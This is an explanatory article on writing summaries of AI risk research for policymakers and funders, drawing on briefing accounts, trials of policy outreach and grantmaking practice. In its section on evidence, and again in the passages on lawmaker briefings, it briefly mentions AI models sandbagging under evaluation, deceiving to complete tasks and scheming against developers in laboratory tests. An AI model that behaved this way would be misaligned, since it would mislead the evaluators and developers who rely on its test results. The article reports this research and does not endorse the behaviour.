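# Executive summaries of AI risk research for policymakers and funders

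## What an executive summary of AI risk research is

An executive summary is a short opening section of a report that lets a decision maker act without reading the rest. AI risk research is the study of the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do, and of ways to prevent it. Most of it now concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can perform many tasks. The harms fall into three broad groups: deliberate misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks or work on biological weapons; malfunctions, which range from false answers to systems that nobody can bring back under control; and wider social effects, such as lost jobs.

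Summaries of AI risk research go to legislators and officials, foundations that fund research, and company executives who decide whether to release a model. Many of these readers never open the full document. The main international assessment of the field, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is about 150 pages long before its references, and its executive summary is three pages. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also chaired the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The UK government published only the executive summary of that edition in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, so officials who read one of those languages but not English could not read the rest.

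### The executive summary and related documents

People often use the names of short documents loosely. The usual differences are these:

| Document | Reader | Length | Purpose | Recommends action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | Managers, officials, funders | One to five pages | To let the reader decide without the full report | Usually |
| Abstract | Other researchers | About 200 words | To help the reader judge whether the paper is relevant | Rarely |
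| Policy brief | Officials and legislators | A few pages | To present evidence on one question, with no longer report attached | Usually |
| One-page note | Legislators and their staff | One page | To get one message across quickly | Often |
| Summary for policymakers | Governments | About 30 pages for a climate assessment | To state the main findings of a scientific assessment | No |

Writing guides disagree about the length of an executive summary. The Texas A&M University Writing Center's *Executive Summaries* suggests one or two double-spaced pages, or about five percent of the full report. The US Naval Postgraduate School's Graduate Writing Center gives its students a range of two to five pages in *Executive Summaries and Abstracts*. Health research has a fixed format called 1:3:25, which BetterEvaluation's *Reader-friendly writing* describes as one page of main messages, a three-page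 executive summary and 25 pages of findings and methods. Five percent of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would be seven or eight pages, but its summary is less than half that long.

An executive summary is longer than an abstract and, more importantly, readers use it differently. Researchers use abstracts to find papers, and an abstract may give as much room to methods as to results. An executive summary stresses results, and the NPS Graduate Writing Center says it should give someone who reads nothing else a solid understanding of the whole document. USC Libraries calls it a "mini-paper" with a focus on recommendations.

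Business-writing advice about recommendations fits AI risk research badly. The Texas A&M University Writing Center expects recommendations to fill most of the summary and tells writers to "sell your solution", while also telling them not to gloss over limitations. Writers can do both only when their evidence is strong. For weak evidence, the Canadian Health Services Research Foundation's *Reader-Friendly Writing* gives better advice. It tells writers to name the questions that remain open instead of inventing definitive recommendations that the research cannot support or falling back on "more research is needed".

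A summary for policymakers avoids the problem by recommending nothing. The format comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body through which governments assess climate science. The IPCC (2013) defines such a summary as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral" in its procedures. Government representatives discuss and agree on it line by line, which the IPCC calls approval. The underlying chapters get only "acceptance", without line-by-line discussion, so governments examine the summary more closely than the science it rests on. Bengio and colleagues call their three pages an executive summary but also make no policy recommendations, so a document's name doesn't reliably show whether it contains advice.

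Policy briefs vary more. Some only summarise research, some list options, and others argue for one of them. The shortest version is the one-pager, which an adviser can read on the way to a meeting. IHPI's *General Guide to Writing a One-Pager/Issue Brief* (2025), from a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, warns writers not to over-promise in the title and tells them always to include a date. The date is especially important for AI because a test result can be out of date within a few months.

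### Why the conclusion comes first

Military staff learn to put the conclusion at the top of a document. Someone who has studied a question for a month tends to write it up in the order they learned it, with the background first and the answer last. The U.S. Army War College's *USAF Writing Course* compares this to "the clue-by-clue pattern of mystery stories" and recommends ordering information from most to least important, as a newspaper article does. This puts answers before explanations and requests before justifications. To find the opening, a writer should ask which sentence they would keep if they could keep only one.

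This order suits people who stop reading early, because they have already seen what matters most. There is some evidence that readers do stop early. *Survey of Reader Preferences Concerning the Format of NASA Technical Reports* (Pinelli, Glassman and Cordle, 1982) describes a survey of 287 technical managers that Turner published in 1974. Of those managers, 87% read the summary of a technical report, 55% the conclusions, 43% the introduction, 12% the main body and 5% the appendices. More managers read the conclusions than the introduction, which suggests that some of them skipped ahead to look for the answer. These figures are half a century old and come from engineering firms, so they are weak evidence of how many ministers read a main text today. The same report describes a 1970 field experiment in which Thompson asked 85 engineers and scientists how they decided what to do with the reports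 and journals that reached their desks. They made 57% of the decisions from the title, so a misleading title can do harm before anyone reaches the summary.

When the most important material comes first, caveats (the conditions or limits under which a finding holds) tend to come last, and readers who stop early miss them. A caveat that would change the reader's decision belongs in the same sentence as the conclusion.

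### What the evidence consists of

A summary of AI risk research usually draws on several kinds of evidence, and they support quite different claims.

A **capability evaluation** tests what an AI model can do under stated conditions. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. In red-teaming, which is more flexible, people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do so at least under those conditions. Failure is much weaker evidence of what it cannot do, because results depend on the prompt and on the tools that the testers provide. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it is therefore difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. A red team that finds no problem has not shown that the risk is low. High scores can also mislead, because developers may have trained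 the model on the test questions, or because a multiple-choice format lets it reach the right answer by a shortcut. In some experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

An **uplift trial** compares people who do a task with an AI system against people who do it without one. The difference in their performance is the uplift. This is often closer to what an official wants to know, since most misuse involves a person and a model together. One study found that a model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model will perform together. The result is still specific to the people, task and model in the trial. It can also contradict what the participants think. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, when it slowed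 them down by 19% on complex coding tasks.

A **time horizon** is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best systems Bengio and colleagues considered, the horizon in software development was just over two hours at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These figures are for well-specified software tasks, and it is unclear how far they apply to other work.

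Expert surveys can show what people who know a field believe and how widely they differ, but the majority can still be wrong, and the results depend on whom the researchers asked. In the Delphi method, researchers give a panel several rounds of questionnaires to build a consensus, so some of the final agreement may come from the procedure itself.

**Forecasts** estimate future events from past and present data. They are useful for planning but depend heavily on their assumptions. In their chapter on capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues give two figures for the growth in computing power behind the largest models. Forecasts suggest that 125-fold growth is possible without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. Growth would be roughly 3,000-fold if computing power kept increasing about fivefold a year until 2030. The two figures are compatible because the first estimates what is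 possible within those limits, while the second extends the current trend. A summary that gives only one figure and omits its assumption could be wrong by a factor of more than twenty.

**Laboratory demonstrations of unwanted behaviour** are experiments in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model does something its developers did not intend. For example, researchers have trained models to produce false information in order to complete a task, and found that this behaviour can persist despite safety measures. A demonstration proves that the behaviour is possible but does not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues also warn that such findings may not generalise to the real world.

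**Incident reports**, by contrast, record events that happened outside a laboratory, including failures that no test had anticipated. But they don't include the total number of uses, so they can't show how often harm occurs. For instance, harm from AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. A rise in reports might mean more harm or only more reporting.

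### Why AI risk is hard to summarise

Results go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, and they describe reviews such as their own as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". They gave a time horizon of two hours, but by May 2026 METR, which makes these measurements, listed a newer model at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Major laws typically take years to draft and pass, so a legislator may well vote based on an outdated figure.

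The worst outcomes have the least direct evidence. Nobody has observed a permanent loss of control over an AI system, so research on it relies on theory, modelling and controlled experiments. There is now solid real-world evidence for cyberattacks and AI-generated media. These risks look alike in a list of bullet points, so a reader could easily assume the theoretical ones are as well established as the others, or dismiss all of them as speculation.

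Experts also disagree on questions that matter for policy. In the 2024 interim report, some expected slow progress, some rapid and some extremely rapid, and they disagreed about whether humanity might lose control of AI. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found little consensus on whether progress up to 2030 would level off, continue or accelerate. Averaging these views would produce a moderate forecast that perhaps none of the experts holds. A summary is more accurate if it describes the disagreement and the questions behind it, in this case whether data and energy will run short and whether AI systems will speed up AI research.

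Finally, much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the systems. They keep private much of what they know about their training data, safety problems during development and internal test results, sometimes for good reasons such as security and trade secrets. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The exact wording of company findings is therefore important. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Their tests had not settled the question, so shortening this to "AI helps novices build biological weapons" would report a finding the developers never made.

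### The evidence dilemma

For governments, these difficulties create what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts early may adopt measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers have and others lack. Commercial competition and slow institutions make it worse, and would cause problems even if the evidence were good.

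The executive summary describes the danger of acting too early slightly differently from the full text. In the introduction and the chapter on risk management, the danger is that measures may be "ineffective or even harmful". In the summary, it is that governments may entrench ineffective measures. The summary keeps the idea that bad policy is hard to undo but leaves out the possibility that policy could cause harm. Someone who read only the summary might think early action a little safer than the full text suggests.

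Bengio and colleagues do not say which mistake is worse, and there is probably no general answer, because it depends on how severe the harm could be and how easily a government could reverse the measure. Some measures ease the dilemma by producing evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have called for and begun to introduce steps such as safety evaluations, disclosure by developers and incident reporting, though it is too early to know how useful these will be.

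### A test for misleading summaries

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is not in itself a fault. A summary misleads if someone who reads only the summary would reasonably make a different decision from someone who reads the full report. This test assumes that both readers have the same aims and powers, since people with different aims can read the same report and disagree in good faith about what to do.

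Under this test, a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to buy AI tools for a team of experienced programmers, and a summary of the study above mentions only that developers believed the tools made them more productive. The manager would probably buy the tools based on that true statement, but might well decide against them after reading the whole study and learning about the 19% slowdown. A summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that omits how neural networks work, however, leaves out many pages but probably doesn't change how anyone votes.

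Which details matter depends on the reader. A caveat about which model the researchers tested may make no difference to a foundation choosing a field to support, but it could settle a regulator's decision about whether that model may go on sale. The test is limited because it compares a summary only with its report, so a faithful summary of a bad study would pass.

Writers can try a rough version of the test before publishing. IHPI advises them to show a draft to non-experts and ask what they took from it. For a summary of AI risk research, it would be better to ask the non-experts what they would now do, and to ask the same of a colleague who has read the full report.

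## What legislators, officials and their staff need from a summary

People with very different jobs in government read summaries of AI risk research. Elected members vote, speak in debates and answer to constituents. Their personal staff cover whatever the member has to deal with that week. Committee staff prepare hearings and work on bills in one policy area. Officials advise ministers and draft detailed rules, and ministers decide what the government will propose.

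In the US Congress, the person who takes a meeting about AI is often a fairly junior member of staff. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 such meetings, which Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working on policy projects at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Orpheus ranks the roles in an office by influence, from the chief of staff down through the legislative director, legislative assistant and legislative correspondent to interns and fellows. Most of the meetings were with legislative assistants and correspondents, who would have to explain anything they learned to someone more senior. However, even an intern can have real influence if the member of Congress trusts them on a subject.

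UK legislators have fewer staff to send. Leticia García Martínez briefs parliamentarians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. A peer may therefore have nobody else to check or explain a summary.

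Officials have more time to read documents, but they aren't necessarily expert judges of research. *Evaluating and Using Observational Evidence*, a 2016 study comparing policymakers with epidemiologists, reports that the policymakers had a limited understanding of what makes evidence good and no standard way to assess it. Only a few referred to academic sources. They also complained that research and policy run on different timescales.

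### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

García Martínez has published two accounts of her meetings. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed over 70 parliamentarians from different parties. The later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She gave 126 of them to parliamentarians and only 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%.

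In her first account, she estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. The figure is based on her impressions, without a test of knowledge, and comes from a campaign group's own record, which has no control group. It also covers only parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting. They might have been more interested in AI than their colleagues, or less knowledgeable, since members who already knew the subject might have seen no need for a briefing. The estimate is still useful to writers, because even if the true figure were 60%, a summary that assumed familiarity with AI would lose most of its readers.

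Polite feedback is a poor guide to whether a reader has understood. García Martínez found that parliamentarians rarely criticise a briefing face to face, and Orpheus found the same with congressional staff. Both looked for actions instead, such as an introduction to a colleague. A third of the lawmakers García Martínez had met by May 2025 publicly backed ControlAI's campaign. Their support shows that they were willing to take a position, but not how well they understood the research behind the campaign.

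She thinks it is very important that a member can repeat a point. A member who takes a public position has to explain it to constituents, colleagues and journalists in their own words, and will avoid a subject they can't explain. She therefore uses short lines such as "AI is grown, not built", which means that developers train a system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. But people can repeat a memorable line without its explanation. Someone who heard only this one might think developers have no control over what they make, although they choose the training data and decide whether to release the result.

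The version of a research finding that officials will repeat has to include the conditions under which it holds. A member could say in a debate that "on clearly specified software tasks, the best AI systems of late 2025 could finish a two-hour job about half the time." "AI can do two hours of skilled work" is easier to remember, but it is wrong. Politicians can keep a hedge if the source words it in a way that is easy to say. García Martínez quotes a speech at the 2025 Munich Security Conference in which Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, cited that year's International AI Safety Report as a reason to consider the *possibility* that risks will come from AI models themselves and not only from people who misuse them.

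She lists "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" among the terms likely to confuse readers. Unspoken beliefs are harder to deal with because a glossary won't correct them. One parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop an AI system that posed unacceptable risks. Others assume that a system must be conscious or evil before it can scheme against its developers. A summary that reports scheming in a laboratory test should describe what the model did and add that the result doesn't depend on the model being conscious.

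A parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Awareness alone, the member said, would be no help after they went home. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier in a meeting. She wants to win support for a policy, but a neutral summary can meet the same need by stating which decisions the reader can make.

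### What congressional offices ask for

Staff in Washington had similar gaps in their knowledge in 2023. They asked Orpheus what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced systems. They also asked how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked whether Orpheus had a draft bill, preferably something short that already looked like one. But only about a tenth of the offices were considering introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's, so few could have used a draft bill directly.

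Orpheus had been working on a response of more than 20 pages to a government consultation on AI accountability, and later wished the response had been much shorter. Halfway through the trip, Orpheus started bringing a printed page to meetings that explained the organisation and summarised its ideas, and regretted not doing so from the start. These meetings took place more than three years ago, and many staff will have learned a good deal about AI since, but they probably still have as many subjects to cover.

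Legislators sometimes lack information about the law. García Martínez quotes a forum author called Mass_Driver, who met with at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Some of those offices worked on the Judiciary Committee. A summary of a safety evaluation might describe the test accurately but leave these readers unaware that employees who report a bad result have no protection.

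Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) studied legislative staff and the science and engineering fellows who spend a year working in members' offices. They conclude in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* that Congress most often uses scientific information to support positions it already holds, and less often to form new policy. An office that already has a position may search a summary for one sentence that supports it, which is another reason to keep the main caveat in the same sentence as the finding.

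### Experiments on written summaries

There is far more advice about writing for policymakers than evidence on whether the advice works. In *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016) looked for controlled studies of summaries based on systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question by a fixed method. They screened more than 10,000 records and found six randomised trials. Researchers asked about use in decisions in only two of these, and found little or no difference between the groups. But most of the trials compared one format with another, so this doesn't mean a summary is no better than nothing.

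Readers rated some summaries as slightly easier to understand than full reviews, but those ratings don't show that they understood the summaries better. In one trial, Opiyo and colleagues gave Kenyan healthcare professionals either a full review or a version that began with a short summary. Those with the summary found the material more accessible, but there was no clear difference in how many questions the two groups answered correctly. For the policymakers in that trial, Petkovic and colleagues report slightly better understanding with the summary, with an odds ratio of 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 3.54, so the summary could also have made understanding worse.

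In another trial, Masset and colleagues emailed a policy brief about agricultural programmes to people who normally read such briefs. Readers with no opinion about the evidence tended to form one, while those who already had an opinion mostly kept it. Half of the participants dropped out before the first follow-up, so this finding is tentative. Orpheus found that most congressional staff had no strong prior views on AI risk. If the same pattern holds for them, the first summary they read could shape their opinion, and a correction might not undo it.

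Legislators and their staff may also want different things from a summary. Brownson and colleagues sent US state legislators, staff and administrators each one of four briefs on breast cancer screening, which focused on either data or a personal story and used either state or local figures. They asked readers to rate how likely they were to use the brief, from 1 to 5. Legislators gave the data-focused brief with state figures 4.1, while staff gave it 2.5. Staff preferred the story-focused brief with state figures, which they gave 3.4. Only 35% of the people contacted responded, and the study covered one topic in one country, so it is too little evidence to conclude that staff need stories. But it is some evidence against the common assumption that politicians want anecdotes and leave the numbers to their staff.

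Some evidence also supports keeping caveats out of footnotes. Vandvik and colleagues tested two versions of a results table on a panel that wrote medical guidelines. Panellists were more likely to answer questions about the period a result covered when that period appeared in the table rather than only in a footnote. They were medical experts who had agreed to study the evidence, so a busy assistant seems even less likely to look for a footnote.

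### Experiments on outreach

Trials of outreach, in which researchers contact policymakers directly, have produced somewhat clearer effects. The best-known US trial, reported in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to two groups. The control group got publicly available written resources. In the other group, trained staff asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with suitable researchers, who could also write briefs or comment on draft bills. Only about 16% of the offices had anyone with a doctorate.

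Crowley and colleagues distinguish three uses of research. An office can use it to understand an issue (conceptual use), to make a specific policy decision (instrumental use), or to defend or attack an existing proposal (tactical use). Offices that received the outreach placed 7% more value on conceptual use than the control group, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the other two uses. In the six months after the programme began, 23.3% more of them introduced bills containing research language. This measure is limited because a bill could qualify by calling for a study, and nobody assessed whether the bills were any better. But the control offices also had written material, so the trial is some evidence that contact with researchers adds something beyond documents.

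Staff use such a contact when they have one. In an earlier pilot of the same programme, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers, policy analysis and other evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

The strongest evidence about actual policy comes from an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention, described in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained the letters, showed a template and presented the results of six studies without jargon or regression tables. Those who came took home a printed policy brief. The researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent such reminders.

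Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. To estimate the effect of attending, Hjort and colleagues in effect compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't:

effect of attending = difference in adoption ÷ difference in attendance

Attending raised adoption by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, from about 32% in the control group. This estimate avoids comparing keen mayors with the rest. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21. The average effect across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, was about four points.

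Reminder letters are cheap, simple and not very controversial, unlike most proposals to regulate AI. A trusted organisation also hosted the sessions. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, saw the results of studies on early childhood programmes. They changed their beliefs more when a study had a large sample, though probably less than statistical theory would recommend, and about a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all. Readers like these evidently use sample size, which takes only a few words to report.

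Two later trials tested email, the way many summaries reach legislators. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, sent fact sheets of one or two pages to 3,034 US state legislators and their staff for about a year during the COVID-19 pandemic, and sent nothing to 1,016 others. Each email came from a named researcher who answered replies. Legislators in the email group published 24% more social media posts that contained research language about COVID-19, but 31% fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge. This is weaker evidence than the Brazilian experiment, because legislators can use research language in a post without understanding the study behind it.

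Evidence that engages one party's legislators may not engage the other's. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether economic evidence and local data would make US state legislators engage more with material on childhood trauma and mental health. A university researcher sent the legislators two personalised emails, two weeks apart. Economic evidence and local data affected Democrats and Republicans differently.

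None of these trials concerned AI risk. Even general surveys of how legislators use research are quite new. *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, by Long, Green and colleagues, describes a survey they developed and gave to 80 congressional staff. For AI, writers still depend mostly on the accounts of people who hold the meetings.

### A format for these readers

The table sets out a format that follows from these needs, with the evidence for each part.

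| Feature | Need it meets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One page, with a link to the full report | Staff cover many subjects | Requests and experience; none of these trials isolated length |
| Conclusion first | Readers stop early | Custom, and old surveys of technical managers |
| Main caveat beside the finding | An office may quote one sentence | Indirect: one trial with medical experts |
| Terms explained where they occur | Most readers know little about AI | Briefers' experience |
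| Size and number of studies | Readers must judge how much weight to give a result | An experiment with Brazilian officials |
| A decision the reader can make | "What can I do about it?" | Briefers' experience; the Brazilian session included a template, but nobody tested it separately |
| A named researcher to contact | Questions come up later | Part of two US outreach programmes that had some effect |

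Most of this advice is still based on custom. The researchers in the US trials tested contact, relevance and brevity together, so no one can tell which of them caused the effect. The advice is still worth following because it takes little effort, but writers shouldn't claim that a one-page summary has proven effects.

A summary's line about decisions has to fit the reader's powers. An MP can question a minister, speak in a debate or propose an amendment. A member of the Scottish Parliament can't amend a bill at Westminster, so a line suggesting an amendment there would be useless to them. Congressional staff can draft bill text or suggest questions for a hearing, and an official may be able to set conditions on what a department buys. This line is the part to rewrite for each reader, while the findings and caveats stay the same.

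A note for an MP about the safeguards that several developers added in 2025 could begin: "AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models do help." The next line could name a decision, such as whether Parliament should require companies to share these test results with the government. This gives the MP a question to raise without telling them how to vote. An official would need more detail, including which results to ask for and whether the department already has the power to demand them.

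### Research or advocacy?

In a series of forum posts that García Martínez quotes, Mass_Driver argued that if so few legislators know the basic facts, it is better to spend money on telling them than on further studies. In May 2025 Mass_Driver estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and said that the ratio was backwards. On this view, the main problem is AI developers' bad private incentives. Publishing a paper doesn't change those incentives, but politicians could if someone explained the problem to them in person.

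On the other side, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, by Mass_Driver's count. Many of them presumably worked on unrelated matters such as tax and competition, so the imbalance on AI safety is smaller than the figure suggests, but probably still large.

García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more resources, though she puts little emphasis on the ratio. She also calls research "a necessary first step". In her meetings, she uses experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, to explain how people might lose control of AI. Without such experiments she could cite only expert opinion, and parliamentarians sometimes answer that company executives exaggerate the dangers to attract investment. Requests for draft legislation also require research, because somebody has to work out what a rule should cover and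 whether it would help.

The disagreement depends partly on why legislators don't act. Sometimes nobody has told them what is already known, as with the whistleblower laws, and another study wouldn't help. In other cases nobody knows the answer yet, such as how much today's AI systems would help a novice make a biological weapon, and meetings can't settle that. Counting researchers and advocates doesn't show which problem is more common.

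The Brazilian experiment partly supports both sides. Good research on reminder letters had existed for years, and many mayors acted on it only after somebody presented it to them, which is Mass_Driver's point. But the instructor had six studies to present, and few proposals for governing AI have comparable evidence. The mayors might also have followed a recommendation that had no evidence behind it. In that case, outreach could spread a bad policy as easily as a good one, and advocates would need research to know which policies to promote.

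Who writes the summary also matters. Scott and colleagues cite earlier work in which policymakers rated university research more trustworthy than research from advocacy groups and think tanks. One participant in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* wished academics would get in touch more often, so that evidence, rather than lobbyists, would drive ideas for bills. An advocate may therefore do better to bring a summary by independent researchers, with their names and contact details on it, and put the campaign's request on a separate page.

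## What funders need from a summary

A funder has to decide where the next sum of money would do the most good. An excellent research group can still be a poor choice if another donor would pay for the same work anyway. The funder can also keep the money and spend it later.

Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest funder of AI safety work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its AI safety giving in 2025 at $400 million across 226 grants, with 70 staff, and forecasts $1 billion in 2026. The people who approve these grants rely heavily on a summary. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator typically spends one to three months investigating a proposal and then writes up the case for senior colleagues, who often decide within two weeks, usually without asking the applicant for anything more. Over 99.5% of the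 grants approved at this stage are eventually funded.

### What the decision depends on

To make this decision, a funder needs to know five things:

1. how large the problem is, and which part of it the project addresses
2. what the money would buy
3. what would happen without the grant
4. what the main uncertainty is
5. what result would show that the grant had failed

The size of the problem is the easiest thing to describe in a summary and often the least useful. Many applicants in this field can say that they work on preventing a global catastrophe, so this doesn't distinguish one proposal from another. A funder learns more from reading which part of the problem the project would change.

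A summary can save funders time by describing what the project would do at two or three levels of funding. In a list of questions for its grant staff, Open Philanthropy describes asking applicants what they would do with twice the money they requested. Most had never thought about it, because they were trying to guess how much they could get. One such conversation began with a proposal for a universal flu vaccine and led to a larger grant that also covered software for designing proteins.

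The third point is harder to establish because money is fungible. A well-funded organisation may offer a donor an attractive project that it would carry out anyway, so the grant really pays for something else. Open Philanthropy tells its staff to ask why the applicant can't do the project with money it already has. Staff also try to contact any other funder who should logically be interested.

The same staff look for the main uncertainty by imagining why a thoughtful friend might expect the grant to have no impact. They include this objection in their write-up, along with the reasons they don't find it decisive.

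Funders record predictions that someone can later check. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the practice of giving numerical probabilities began in early 2016. Naming a result in advance is especially useful because Coefficient Giving doesn't require formal written reports by default. Investigators commonly check in every six months, and without an agreed standard they could interpret almost any news as progress.

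### What AI safety applicants have to write

The first document a funder reads is often very short. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research asked for a 300-word expression of interest. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on the form.

Before the full application, Coefficient Giving's governance team looked mainly at the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and theory of change, meaning the steps by which the project would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Staff examined the budget and the project's risks more closely in the full application. They wanted applicants to show that they could tell which risks mattered most, not to list every possible one.

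The published criteria don't include what would happen without the grant. Applicants should probably address this anyway, since the investigator is likely to ask.

### Reasoning transparency

The governance call includes a request for "reasoning transparency" under strategic judgement. The term comes from a guide of that name by Muehlhauser (2017), then at Open Philanthropy. He starts from the reader's question of how far an analysis should change their mind, and he recommends three steps.

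The writer opens by summarizing the main conclusions and links each one to the section that supports it. A funder who doubts one claim can then check it without reading the rest.

Next, the writer says which considerations matter most to the conclusion. Muehlhauser criticises his own report on carbohydrates and obesity for leaving this out, because readers couldn't tell that randomised trials had influenced him most. When a proposal lists ten arguments without ranking them, a reader who refutes the weakest may think the whole case has failed.

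Finally, the writer states how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support it has. They can express confidence with a word such as "likely", or with a probability or range if the claim is important enough. The support might be a careful reading of studies the writer is qualified to judge, a quick skim, the opinion of an expert whom the writer can't assess, or only a vague impression. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser wrote that one measure of sleep "supposedly (I haven't checked)" agrees well with another. He also guessed that a large trial would cost $20–50 million, but said he was relying on vague memories of conversations and could be off by up to a factor of ten. Readers can use such remarks to judge how far to rely on each claim, though few journals would print them.

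Writing this way takes time. Muehlhauser describes how the charity evaluator GiveWell used 125 endnotes in its review of one malaria charity, and he thinks most writers shouldn't go that far. A writer who claims 70% confidence may still be right much less often than that, and stating a weak argument clearly doesn't make it stronger. Applicants who admit their doubts could also lose money to applicants who hide them, so the method works only if funders reward it. Funders could start by naming it as a criterion.

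### Making a vague sentence transparent

Suppose that a training programme tells a funder: "Our fellowship has been highly effective at bringing talented people into AI safety." A transparent version, with invented figures, might read:

> Of the 40 people who finished our 2024 fellowship, 14 now work full-time on AI safety, according to their employers' websites. We are about 70% confident that between 2 and 9 of them would be doing something else without the fellowship. We based this range mainly on a survey of the fellows, who may have wanted to please us. We have not compared them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If that comparison showed no difference, we would conclude that the fellowship had failed.

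Anyone can check the first sentence. The second is a judgement, and the third shows how fragile that judgement is. The last two cover what the funder should do about the uncertainty, which might mean paying for the comparison before renewing the grant. The new version is less flattering and would fill more than a quarter of a 300-word application, so a writer has room to treat only the claim on which the decision depends this way.

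### The dispute over public grant summaries

Funders usually publish much thinner summaries than the ones they use to make decisions. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £845,790 (about $1.04 million) for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which trains people for technical jobs in AI alignment. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the three-sentence public summary, which gives the amount, the programme's purpose, the date of an earlier grant and the budget area. It leaves out how many earlier participants found such jobs and whether ARENA would have gone ahead without the money. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* covers a $1,167,513 grant in two sentences.

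Until 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth write-up of most grants. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016), Karnofsky, one of its founders, explained why it had stopped. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about AI risk that gave only a broad outline of the organisation's thinking, much of which came from long conversations with experts that were hard to set out for the public. General readers rarely sent useful criticism because they couldn't see the full case.

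Karnofsky also worried that controversy might expose staff to harassment and that details of a policy grant could help opponents anticipate the recipient's plans. Investigators had also begun to write separate internal documents, so a public write-up had become extra work. Open Philanthropy kept its grants database and continued to explain its general strategy. EA Funds, which makes grants from several donor-supported funds, also replaced its reasoned public reports with a database because the reports took so much time.

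Critics object that funders could publish more than one paragraph without publishing a full internal analysis, and that outsiders can't find mistakes in reasoning they never see. Open Philanthropy later stopped publishing its predictions about individual grants too, which makes its record harder to check. Old write-ups can help with this. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), the chief executive revisits a footnote in the public write-up of an early grant to a housing group, and gives the grant as an example of a success that hadn't looked especially promising.

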